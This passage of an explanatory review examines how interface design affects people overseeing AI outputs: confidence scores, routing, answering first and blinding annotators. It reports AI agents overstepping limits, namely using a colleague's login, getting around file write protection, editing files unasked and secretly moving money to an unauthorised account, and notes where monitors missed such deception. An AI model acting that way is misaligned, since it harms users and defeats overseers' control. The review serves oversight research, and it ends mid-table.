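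They tested this in five experiments with 731 people in total. Each person saw a maze with four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. They measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, with no comparison to an unaided group.

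- In small and medium mazes, drawing the route made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance, because following a line is far easier than searching a maze of that size.
- A route written out as "left, up, right" and so on worked no better than the bare suggestion. It contained the same information as the line, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves.
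- When the part of the route beyond the illegal crossing turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each.
- People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

In the last experiment, people also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations for harder mazes.

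The mazes are a best case because the explanation works as a proof. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, and if it crosses one, the suggestion has no support. Readers can't check an explanation of a factual claim this way, because it can quote real sources, read smoothly and still reach the wrong conclusion. They have to go through the sources and consider what might be missing from them.

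On this account, the reasoning in the DeepMind assistant's output did little to make checking easier, since anyone who wanted to verify it still had to read the quoted passages, and the verdict made it easier to skip checking. Hiding both leaves people with the passages and no verdict to accept without checking, which may be why they used the passages better. Neither study measured effort in a way that could confirm this.

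The results on bonuses are harder to reconcile, because bonuses reduced over-reliance in the maze task but not in the fact-checking study. The payment schemes may explain part of the difference. Paying 50 cents for each maze rewards every careful check, while a lump sum for reaching 80% doesn't depend much on any one sentence. Extra effort may also help less in fact-checking, since a rater can read every passage twice and still miss the error, while anyone who looks at a maze long enough will find the wall that the route crosses.

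### Two candidate answers

One compromise between showing a verdict and showing only evidence is to show the model's two best answers and let people choose. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried this with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. Each answer came with a brief explanation. The test covered the questions on which the model was least confident, as did the DeepMind study, which had the same lead researcher.

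On 122 such questions, people were right 28.4% of the time unaided and 38.3% of the time with the two candidates. The model alone was right 37.7% of the time. The candidates raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the definition used so far, because people did no worse on the model's mistakes than they would have done alone. The display offered a second option but gave people little help in catching those mistakes. They tended to settle on whichever answer came first and discount the other, even when the other was right. Showing the two in random order would at least stop the model's top answer from always coming first, but the study didn't test that.

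The result looks better than the one for the DeepMind verdict displays mainly because the assistant was more accurate relative to the people it helped. The DeepMind assistant was less accurate than unaided people on items where its confidence was low, so following it made them less accurate. GPT-5-mini was more accurate than unaided people even on the questions where its confidence was lowest, so following it usually improved their answers. As models get better, this will probably be true of more tasks, and displays that people simply follow will then produce higher overall accuracy.

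Xu and colleagues also tried breaking each question into smaller ones and asking people about only the parts the model was unsure about. The model then combined all the partial answers into a final one. Accuracy rose by 25 points on reading-comprehension questions and fell by about 42 on graduate-level science questions, but the sets averaged only about 15 questions, so a few answers could produce changes this large. Accuracy didn't change at all on the three sets about deception, which the researchers traced to the smaller questions the model wrote. Given a conversation in which an AI might be acting suspiciously while offering gardening advice, the model listed questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was being deceptive.

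## Showing or hiding the model's confidence

In the DeepMind fact-checking study, some raters saw the assistant's confidence score. The software also used the score to decide which sentences a person needed to check, which can be done without showing it to anyone. Either use works only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, and that depends partly on how the researchers calculate the score.

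### Calculating a confidence score

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives its most common answer. If it labels a sentence accurate in 31 of 50 samples and inaccurate in the other 19, its verdict is "accurate" and its confidence is 31/50 = 0.62.

In the study by Jain and colleagues, a sentence with this score would only just have gone to a person, because the software accepted the model's verdict on anything above 0.62. Chance can change the outcome in such cases. The software discarded samples in the wrong format before counting, so if it had dropped two of the 19 samples that gave a different verdict, the same 31 votes would have given 31/48, or about 0.65, and the software would have accepted the model's verdict. Even without discards, the standard error of the score is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50), or about 0.07,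 so a second run could easily give 0.55 or 0.69.

Another method is to have the model state a probability along with its answer. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times, stating its confidence from 0 to 1 each time, and averaged the confidence of the replies that gave the most common answer. This leaves out replies with other answers. If the 31 samples in the example had an average confidence of 0.85, that would be the score, even though more than a third of all the samples gave a different answer.

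Free-text answers need an extra step, because "Paris" and "the French capital" are the same answer in different words. Software first groups equivalent replies, then measures how widely they are spread across the groups. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of replies in group *i*. The entropy *H* is zero when all replies agree and reaches its maximum, log₂ *k*, when they are spread evenly over *k* groups. Dividing *H* by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. Two groups of 31 and 19 replies have an entropy of about 0.96, where the maximum is 1, so the confidence is only 0.04. If the 19 replies in the smaller group had all given different answers, the confidence would be about 0.40, because no other answer would be nearly as common as the leading one. The share of replies that give the leading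 answer is 0.62 in both cases.

The same 50 samples can therefore score 0.62, 0.85 or 0.04. None of these is necessarily the probability that the answer is right, because a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in all 50 samples.

### Calibration and telling right answers from wrong ones

A confidence score is well calibrated if answers with a score of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Researchers can usually correct a badly calibrated score if they have enough questions with known answers. They measure how often the model was right at each raw score and replace the raw score with that rate. Xu and colleagues did this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the raw score rises. On their test questions, it cut the average gap between GPT-5-mini's stated confidence and its actual accuracy from 18 points to 8.

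But a calibrated score can be useless to an overseer. If a model is right on 70% of questions and the screen shows "70%" next to every answer, the score is calibrated but doesn't help the overseer choose which answers to check. Suppose instead that the screen shows 90% on half the answers and 50% on the other half, and both figures are accurate. The model is still right 70% of the time, but the overseer now knows that most of its errors are among the answers marked 50%.

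The usual measure of this difference is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for the screen that always shows 70% and about 0.74 for the one that shows 90% and 50%. Recalibrating barely affects the AUROC, because it changes the confidence values but not the ranking of the answers.

### Percentages, labels, charts and hedges

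A percentage is precise, but people may not know how to use it. In an experiment described below, Yunfeng Zhang and two colleagues at IBM gave a frequency instead, telling people that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar cases. Jain and colleagues combined a label with a rounded percentage, such as "low (65%)", and told raters to read it as the chance that the assistant had reached the correct verdict. The label is useful because 65% can sound fairly reassuring, although it isn't much better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. Using a label also means that the designer decides which percentages count as "low".

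Colour simplifies the confidence score further. One of the displays Xu and colleagues tested marked answers the model was confident about with a green badge and those with a confidence below 0.8 in orange. This directs people to the answers that need work, but a score of 0.79 looks the same as one of 0.30.

A chart of the model's track record may persuade people to rely on the model more if the record is good, but it doesn't show them which answers to doubt. Even a good record doesn't always persuade people. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet their accuracy after seeing its answers was only 49.8%. If the AI did as well as usual on these questions, they rejected a lot of good advice. Explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. The test statistics imply only about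 27 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The model can also express doubt in the text of its answer. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) by having 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person doubt, as in the paper's title, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Jain and colleagues cite this study as a sign that words may work better than numbers, but it didn't test that, because it compared hedged answers with unhedged ones.

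A hedge is useful only if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence moved closer to it, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary prose therefore affects how confident people are in an answer, even when the screen shows no confidence figure.

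### Following the figure without becoming more accurate

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was a conventional classifier that used the same eight facts about each person that the workers saw, such as age and occupation. Each worker judged 40 people, chosen so that the classifier's confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Workers made their own prediction, saw some information from the AI, and then chose between their prediction and the AI's. They earned five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one.

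Half the workers saw the AI's confidence figure. They followed the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others followed it about equally often at every confidence level. This was true even for workers who had to decide whether to defer to the AI without seeing its prediction. The workers who saw the figure therefore understood it and used it sensibly, but it made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

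The workers alone were right 65% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 75% of the time. The workers rarely disagreed with the classifier when its confidence was high, so following it more would have helped them little. When its confidence was low, they did no better than it did, and following it less would not have helped. The experiment also had only 36 people on each side of the comparison, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

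The underlying problem can be worked out exactly if the errors of the person and the model are independent. When they disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. If the person is right with probability *h* and the model with probability *m*, the person's chance of being the right one is

*h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]*

When a person and a model disagree, the person is more likely to be right only if their own accuracy, *h*, is greater than the model's confidence, *m*. Someone who is right 52% of the time should follow a model that shows a confidence of just 55%, since the person would be right in only about 47% of their disagreements. To use a confidence figure well, overseers need to know their own accuracy on questions of that kind, and interfaces rarely show this.

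Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage by letting them see each person's marital status and hiding it from the classifier. This made no significant difference, probably because the classifier was almost as accurate without marital status (83% versus 84%).

People and models can do better together than either does alone when they are about equally accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this on three datasets, using a basic display that showed the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Adding explanations didn't improve the results further, and made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. The study doesn't show how much of the original gain came from showing the AI's confidence, but it gives little reason to show an explanation as well.

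### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports that a confidence display improved people's decisions. The researchers showed 108 people photos of 20 pairs of meals and asked which meal in each pair was better for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each pair, people first chose on their own, saw GPT-4o's suggestion and chose again, then received one of six kinds of extra help and made a final choice.

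When shown alone, right and wrong suggestions swayed people about equally. People who disagreed with a wrong suggestion gave up their correct answer 46% of the time, and people who disagreed with a right one accepted it 42% of the time (calculated from the published counts). For 18 participants, the extra help included the model's confidence as a percentage. Their accuracy improved (p = 0.004), and they became better at following right suggestions and ignoring wrong ones.

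Jain and colleagues found that when a verdict was wrong, showing it to raters with a confidence score made them less accurate than giving them no help (p = 0.042).

| | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting income from a profile | Choosing the better of two meals | Judging whether a sentence is accurate |
| Model | Conventional classifier | GPT-4o | A model trained to check facts with a search engine |
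| Source of the figure | The classifier's probability | The model's own stated confidence | Share of repeated samples that agreed |
| Items analysed | Evenly spread over all confidence levels | All 20 pairs | Only sentences with low confidence |
| Accuracy of people alone / model | 65% / 75% | 65% / 78% | 67% (69.3% in one chart's caption) / 60.5% |
| Also on screen | The prediction, for half the workers | The suggestion and an estimate of the user's own chance of being right | The verdict |
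| Compared with | Other people without the figure | The same people before they saw the figure | Other people without any help |

*The accuracies for Chen and colleagues are calculated from counts for all 108 participants.*

Chen and colleagues added confidence to a suggestion people had already seen. Jain and colleagues added a verdict and a confidence score together, so much of the harm could have come from the verdict. When they added confidence to a screen that already showed the verdict, reasoning and evidence, it made almost no difference.

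The range of the confidence scores also matters. On the sentences Jain and colleagues analysed, the assistant's confidence was never above 62%, so the score could do little to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The scores shown to people choosing meals were not restricted in this way. Those people were also less accurate than GPT-4o, so leaning toward the model usually helped them, whereas the fact-checkers were more accurate than their assistant on the uncertain sentences. A score of about 60% described the assistant accurately, but raters could still misuse it because they had no way of knowing that they would be right more often by themselves.

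Chen and colleagues tried to provide that missing information, but their method may have exaggerated the benefit. Their screen also showed the user's own chance of being right, as estimated by GPT-4o from the user's earlier choices. The prompt for this estimate included the correct answer to the current question, so users could infer from a low estimate that their choice was wrong, which they could not do with any real oversight system.

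There was also no group that simply got another chance to answer. One of the other groups had to enter confidence ratings before the final choice and didn't improve significantly, so a third look may not be enough by itself, but groups of 18 are too small to be sure. Even the group that saw confidence figures averaged only about 74%, below the 78% that GPT-4o's suggestions scored across all groups. (The 74% may include answers from before the figures appeared.)

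The two results are compatible, then. The fact-checking study is the better guide to designing screens that show items the model is unsure about, because it had separate groups of about 72 people each and no leak of the correct answer. A direct test would show people the same verdicts with and without a confidence score, over the full range of confidence, and report the results at each level.

### Using confidence to decide who answers

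The alternative is to hide the score and use it only to choose which items go to people, which is called confidence-based routing. The gain in accuracy is easy to calculate:

*gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − the model's accuracy on them)*

Jain and colleagues sent 14.6% of their sentences to people, whose majority vote was 10.8 points more accurate than the model on those sentences. Multiplying the two figures gives 1.6 points, which matches the rise they reported, from 87.7% to 89.3%.

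Routing has a serious drawback for oversight because nobody sees the model's confident mistakes. Jain and colleagues' model was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and about 125 of those errors were above the confidence threshold, so more than half of its mistakes never reached a person. Checking a random sample of the confident answers would at least show how common such mistakes are.

Xu and colleagues tested routing on a much wider range of tasks, with 1,586 questions from eight sources. They used 634 questions to calibrate the scores and choose thresholds, and the other 952 to test the result. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority vote of three people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rules, which also took account of how confident the people were, reached 69.3%. The 0.4-point improvement over GPT-5-mini is four questions, and the researchers estimated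 that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small.

They give two main reasons. First, people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy. Second, they write that the model's confidence was similar on right and wrong answers, so it couldn't be used to identify those questions. The detailed results support the second reason for only some of the tasks.

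| Questions (number in the low-confidence test set) | Model, all test questions | Model, low confidence | People, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that require a web search (20) | 86.7% | 30.0% | 45.0% |
| QuALITY stories (16) | 80.6% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Reasoning puzzles (46) | 61.6% | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| Graduate-level science (12) | 68.2% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Very hard academic questions (11) | 19.3% | 0% | 0% |
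| Spotting deception, three sets (17) | 73.4% | 82.4% | 52.9% |
| All (122) | 68.9% | 37.7% | 35.2% |

*People's scores are majority votes without the model's help. The figures for deception are combined from three sets.*

The model tended to get questions wrong when its confidence was low, except on deception. On the web-search questions, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 30.0% when its confidence was low. Routing still gained little because people mostly found the same questions hard, and their majority vote was no better than the model overall. People were clearly ahead only on the web-search questions, which supplied three of the four extra right answers, and the science questions, which supplied the other. Participants were allowed to use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them completely, which may have made their mistakes more like the model's.

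The confidence scores were useless on the deception questions, which asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. Across 306 transcripts, every way of calculating confidence that Xu and colleagues tried had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level. On the 191 questions chosen for low confidence, the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.81.

This is unfortunate because people and the model made more complementary mistakes in two of the deception sets than elsewhere. In one, people noticed an assistant trying to get a researcher's email address, while the model noticed suspicious links. Routing by type of threat might therefore work better than routing by confidence. But Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the transcripts afterwards and haven't tested them as a routing rule.

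Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised individual accuracy on the uncertain questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the best routing result was still 69.3%. When the model's answer was wrong, people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. Majority-vote accuracy rose much less than individual accuracy, from 35.2% to 38.5%. On the 20 uncertain web-search questions, individuals did slightly better than before, but the majority's accuracy fell from 45% to 30%, the same as the model's. Routing depends on people making different mistakes from the model, and showing them its answers can make their mistakes more like the model's.

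### Sending parts of a question to people

Xu and colleagues also used routing, but within each question. GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of nine smaller ones, and people had to answer those on which its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total. They could also correct its answers to the rest.

This worked best when a question was a chain of facts that people could look up separately. On the uncertain web-search questions, people answered nearly half of the smaller questions, and accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, compared with 30% for the model alone. Human judgment contributed little to the 25-point gain on QuALITY, where the software sent people only 0.5% of the smaller questions and the final accuracy was the same as the model's.

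On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by about 42 points, and only one of 12 answers was correct. These questions required several kinds of expert reasoning at once. On some of them, the model answered every part without human input and with a confidence of at least 0.9, but its final answer was wrong.

The paper's detailed results show an accuracy of zero on deception, with all 17 test transcripts judged wrongly, although its summary lists the result as a change of zero points. People without help had got nine right. In one transcript, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. As in the gardening conversation, none of the smaller questions was about deception. The model answered all 14 questions with high confidence, so the software sent none to a person.

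## When and how the overseer records a judgment

When researchers design the answer form, they decide whether the overseer sees the model's answer before forming a view or after committing to one. They also decide what counts as an answer from the overseer, how long the overseer has and what the overseer learns afterwards. These choices can affect how many of the model's mistakes people catch, even though the model's output stays the same.

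### Answering before or after seeing the model

In the simplest design, the overseer sees everything at once and answers once, like the assisted fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues. In an answer-first design, the overseer answers alone, sees the model's output and may then revise. In a third design, the output stays hidden until the overseer clicks a button to see it.

Answering first is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgment and makes people think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs do this job. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several forcing functions on 199 online workers. The workers saw photos of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time,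 suggested swaps. The experiment had six conditions, and each worker answered 12 scored questions per condition:

- No AI: workers saw only the photo and the answer menus.
- Explanation: the AI's suggestions appeared at once, with the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour.
- Uncertainty: the same, plus a confidence figure when the AI was unsure.
- On demand: workers had to click a button to see the suggestions.
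- Update: workers answered first, then saw the suggestions and could change their answer.
- Wait: a message that the AI was processing the image stayed up for 30 seconds before the suggestions appeared.

The last three are the forcing designs.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI right | ≈40% | ≈72% | ≈67% |
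| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

*"Right ingredient" means choosing the correct ingredient to remove. Figures marked ≈ are estimates calculated from the published averages.*

The forcing designs roughly halved the loss of accuracy from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately were 41 points less accurate than people without it, while people in the forcing designs were 22 points less accurate. The share who followed the AI's wrong choice fell by only about a quarter, from 64% to 48%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also followed fewer of the AI's right suggestions. Based on the table's estimates, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right, so it improves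 overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 80% of the time.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports forcing in general more than it supports answering first. The AI's mistakes were also unusually easy to spot. It went wrong by failing to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so its list of ingredients left out something visible in the photo, a clue that a wrong answer about contract law wouldn't offer. Anyone who had already looked at the meal properly had a good chance of noticing the omission.

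People found the forcing designs significantly more complex than seeing the advice at once, though only by about a third of a point, and no more difficult. The small drops in trust and preference could be due to chance. A more troubling correlation is that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A team that chose its interface by asking overseers which they preferred could easily pick the wrong one.

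Forcing also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues split the workers by how much they said they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got the whole swap right from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it most. The rise among the rest, from 3% to 6%, could be chance. Yet only those who enjoy effortful thinking most trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less. Paid overseers can't switch to a more pleasant tool, so their dislike matters less in a study than it would in a commercial product, though it might still make them careless over a long session.

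### Tests with language models

Later experiments with language models provide less clear support for forcing. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o, half of it wrong, on two logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Everyone answered once before seeing the advice. One version of the advice argued for an answer without naming it, so people had to work out which option it supported. They became better at rejecting wrong advice, but they took significantly longer and may also have followed less of the right advice. Only a one-sentence reminder to verify the information significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. That result comes from only two questions, and it didn't recur when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar.

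Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. An AI planned a writing task and produced a draft, and some of the 214 participants had to answer questions about the plan before they could review the draft. Asking people to find the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to their mental load. As with the meals, people preferred a less effective exercise, finding it more helpful to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. Making them do both exercises may even have been counterproductive.

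However, in the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two orders with a language model, the people who answered first ended up agreeing with the AI more. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes five specialists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and six other physicians who used the AI while they worked. The second group was no less accurate. The specialists' agreement doesn't show over-reliance, since two good diagnosticians will often agree. The groups were also tiny, and all three trainees were in the second one. Still, it would be rash to assume that answering first makes people independent of the model.

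None of these studies truly replicates the meal experiment. Bo and colleagues had all participants answer first, Ghosh and colleagues tested questions about a plan instead, and the study with eleven physicians was too small to be conclusive.

### A first answer or a separate group

Oversight researchers usually collect first answers to measure change. Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether a debate had led people to the right answer or they had already known it. Recchia and colleagues used first answers to check that their questions were hard enough. Before talking to the model, people were right 60% of the time when they said they were not just guessing, so they knew a little.

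Recording a first answer also lets researchers distinguish reliance from agreement. If someone's final answer matches the model's, they may have followed the model's advice or may have had the same answer before seeing it. Bo and colleagues therefore measured reliance only where the first answer differed from the advice, as it did for 87% of the answers to the logic questions.

How much precision a first answer adds depends on the comparison. Suppose that people's scores have a variance of σ² both before and after they see the model, and that the two scores have a correlation of *r*. The variance of each person's change is then

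*2σ²(1 − r)*

To test whether the model helps at all, researchers can measure this change or compare an aided group with a separate unaided one. Even if *r* is zero, measuring the change gives the same precision with half as many people, and it is more precise if *r* is positive. But to test which of two interfaces is better, researchers can compare final scores, which have a variance of σ². Comparing changes is more precise only if *r* is above 0.5.

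When hardly anyone can answer a question, people's first answers are close to random guesses, so the correlation *r* between first and final scores will usually be low. With *r* = 0.2, comparing changes in score takes 60% more people than comparing final scores, because subtracting the first score mostly adds noise. A group that happens to guess badly at first will also seem to improve a lot, as may have happened with the debate readers in Carro and colleagues' study. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using the first answer as a predictor in a regression instead of subtracting it.

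The bigger drawback is that collecting a first answer changes how the overseer behaves. People may stick to an answer because they've already given it, or improve because they get a second look at the question. If Buçinca and colleagues are right, they also become less likely to accept the model's mistakes. Researchers add the step for measurement, but it is then also an intervention, and it is present in every condition of the study.

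Whether asking people to answer before they see the advice makes a study less realistic depends on the job. Bo and colleagues argue that online workers who see the advice immediately have too little stake in the task, which artificially inflates over-reliance. They wanted to imitate a student who tries a problem before turning to a chatbot. To discourage clicking through, they paid bonuses for correct first answers as well as final ones. But someone who labels hundreds of model outputs a day reads the output first and may never form an independent view. For that job, an answer-first study probably makes oversight look better than it is.

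Using a separate unaided group, as Jain and colleagues did, avoids disturbing the people with the assistant and shows how hard each item is without help. However, it requires more participants, and the groups may differ, as they did in that study, where later raters had more practice than earlier ones. An easy compromise is to ask a random half of the aided participants for a first answer. If both halves finish with the same accuracy, asking probably did little harm.

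### Answer formats and non-answers

A forced choice gives researchers a judgment on every item, but a blind guess looks the same as a firm belief. A slider or number box for probabilities fixes this if people understand the scale. Carro and colleagues asked people to choose a statement and then rate their confidence from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100. Someone with no idea which of two statements is true should give each a probability of 50%, but would sensibly report a confidence near 0 on this scale. Researchers therefore can't put these ratings directly into a Brier score. Bo and colleagues' scale from 1 to 5 has the same limitation. The five-step scale in the chat study by Bowman and colleagues avoids it by attaching a percentage to each step, though it records less detail.

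Researchers who collect probabilities need a rule for scoring answers as right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues counted an answer as right if the person gave the correct option a probability above 50%, so an exact 50–50 would count as wrong.

The list of options can also expose careless participants. Buçinca and colleagues included ingredients that weren't on the plate, then excluded 49 people who chose to remove one of these on more than 55% of the questions.

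Jain and colleagues gave their fact-checkers five labels for each sentence: "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed" and "Doesn't require attribution". They counted the last four as judgments that the sentence was inaccurate, even though a fact-checker might choose "Doesn't require attribution" for a harmless sentence that needs no source. Fact-checkers could also skip a sentence or choose "Can't confidently assess", though the instructions discouraged both. The researchers scored "Can't confidently assess" as an incorrect answer.

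That last rule can determine which interface scores higher. In this invented example, overseers make 100 judgments with each of two interfaces, on questions with two possible answers.

| | Interface C | Interface D |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 66 |
| Wrong | 25 | 14 |
| Can't assess | 5 | 20 |
| Accuracy if "can't assess" counts as wrong | 70% | 66% |
| Accuracy if "can't assess" earns half a point | 72.5% | 76% |
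| Accuracy among answered items only | 73.7% | 82.5% |

C scores best under the first rule, and D scores best under the other two. The second rule gives the fairest comparison with a form that forces a choice, because half a point is what a person would earn on average by guessing. The third rule inflates the score of an interface whose users skip the hard questions.

Counting "can't assess" as wrong treats an admission of doubt the same as a false judgment, although in real oversight somebody could send the doubtful item to an expert. Suppose a right judgment is worth 1, a non-answer 0 and a wrong judgment −*k*. Then C is worth 70 − 25*k* and D is worth 66 − 14*k*, so D is better once *k* exceeds 4/11, or about 0.36. For example, D is the better interface if a wrong judgment does half as much harm as a right one does good. Readers can make this comparison only if the researchers publish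 the numbers of right judgments, wrong judgments and non-answers.

The rule probably doesn't explain why the evidence display did well in Jain and colleagues' study. It seems plausible that people who see evidence without a verdict are more willing to admit doubt, and if so, the scoring would have counted against that display.

### Time limits and feedback

A time limit can give overseers the disadvantage that an oversight study needs. Bowman and colleagues used a five-minute timer, which was too short for overseers to read a long story in full, so they needed the model. But it also limited how much they could check. If overseers do badly under such a limit, it may be because they can't spot the model's errors or because they ran out of time. Michael and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by hiding the story, so overseers couldn't read it however long they took.

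There is little evidence on how much a time limit matters. Bowman and colleagues gave everyone the same five minutes per story. Recchia and colleagues allowed longer research in the second wave of their web experiment, but they introduced a bonus at the same time, so nobody can separate the two effects. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment delayed the advice but didn't limit how long people could spend on it. A direct test would give randomly assigned groups five, ten or twenty minutes with the same model and report accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

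Researchers sometimes set a minimum time. In their chat experiment, Recchia and colleagues excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes a question and recruited replacements. This removes people who click at random, but it may also remove hasty overseers, whom a real oversight system would have to cope with.

The evidence on feedback is better, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned whether students saw the correct answers. Only students who saw the answers grew warier of an assistant that was always wrong, so immediate feedback can teach people when to distrust a model. Overseers rarely get immediate feedback in practice, so revealing answers only during training, as Khan and colleagues did, is more realistic. Researchers could also reveal answers to a small random share of items to imitate occasional expert checks.

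### What to hide from the overseer

Overseers may judge the same output differently if they know which model wrote it, what another judge thought of it or which experimental condition it came from. Lim and Neo (2026) hid all three in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, a study of whether AI coding agents do things the user never authorised. A language model judge labelled 1,200 transcripts for three behaviours: using a colleague's login, getting around the write protection on a file, and editing files when the user had only asked questions.

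A human annotator then checked 30 transcripts, ten for each behaviour. Of each ten, the automated judge had flagged four and cleared three, and the other three were borderline. The annotator saw the transcript from the agent's side and the written definition of the behaviour, and could answer "can't tell". Lim and Neo withheld three things:

- The automated judge's verdict, which could have anchored the annotator.
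- The name of the agent's model. The developer of one of the three, Kimi K3, had itself reported that the model was excessively proactive, so an annotator who saw the name might have looked harder for misconduct.
- For the write-protected files, whether the researchers had added an explicit rule against editing them.

The annotator agreed with the automated judge on all ten login cases, eight of the ten write-protection cases, and seven of the ten question-only cases. On the other two write-protection cases, the annotator answered "can't tell". Overall agreement was 25 out of 28 (89%) if those two cases are left out, as Lim and Neo did, or 25 out of 30 (83%) if they count as disagreements.

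In all three disagreements, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, and the annotator didn't think that counted. The written definition covered any edit, so Lim and Neo concluded that the annotator had misread it, and they kept the automated labels. The definition's wording supports their decision, but the choice greatly affects how many cases count. After they reweighted the sample to match the full set of transcripts, only 55% of the cases flagged for this behaviour fitted the annotator's reading.

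Hiding the verdict probably revealed this problem. An annotator who had seen that the judge flagged a changed comment might have reread the definition and agreed, and the sample would have shown perfect agreement on a rule that people interpret in two ways. The sample is too small to show much about rarer problems, though. If the annotator and the judge disagreed on 30% of all write-protection cases, eight random cases would still all match about 6% of the time. Lim and Neo say they meant the check to catch only large errors.

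Blinding makes a study less realistic because, as Recchia and colleagues point out, real overseers will often see or guess the model's answer before they judge it. A blind review therefore shows how well people can judge under favourable conditions. To measure the effect of the verdict as well, researchers can record the blind label, reveal the verdict and let the annotator revise, keeping both labels. To resolve disagreements like the three over comments and documentation, a second blind annotator with a clarified definition would be better than researchers who already know what the automated judge decided.

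## Logging what overseers do

An interaction log is a time-stamped record of what an overseer saw and did while working on a question. It can include an annotator's blind label and the label they give after seeing the model's verdict, but it can also record much more. Final answers show whether people did better with one interface than with another. Researchers usually need the log to find out why, because a right answer looks the same whether the overseer caught the model's mistake or the model didn't make one.

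### What a log should contain

A usable log holds:

- the question, the experimental condition and the question's place in the session
- the exact version of the model, its settings (such as temperature, which controls how much its replies vary) and the full text the software sent it for each reply
- every message and reply, including replies the overseer discarded by asking for a new one, and every reset
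- every link, panel or source the overseer opened, and when they closed it
- every answer and confidence figure, including those the overseer later changed
- a time stamp for each event

Here is an invented log for one question with two possible answers, A and B, where B is correct. The last two columns give the number of messages on the overseer's screen and in the model's context, which is the text the software sends the model to get a reply.

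| Time | Event | Detail | On screen | In context |
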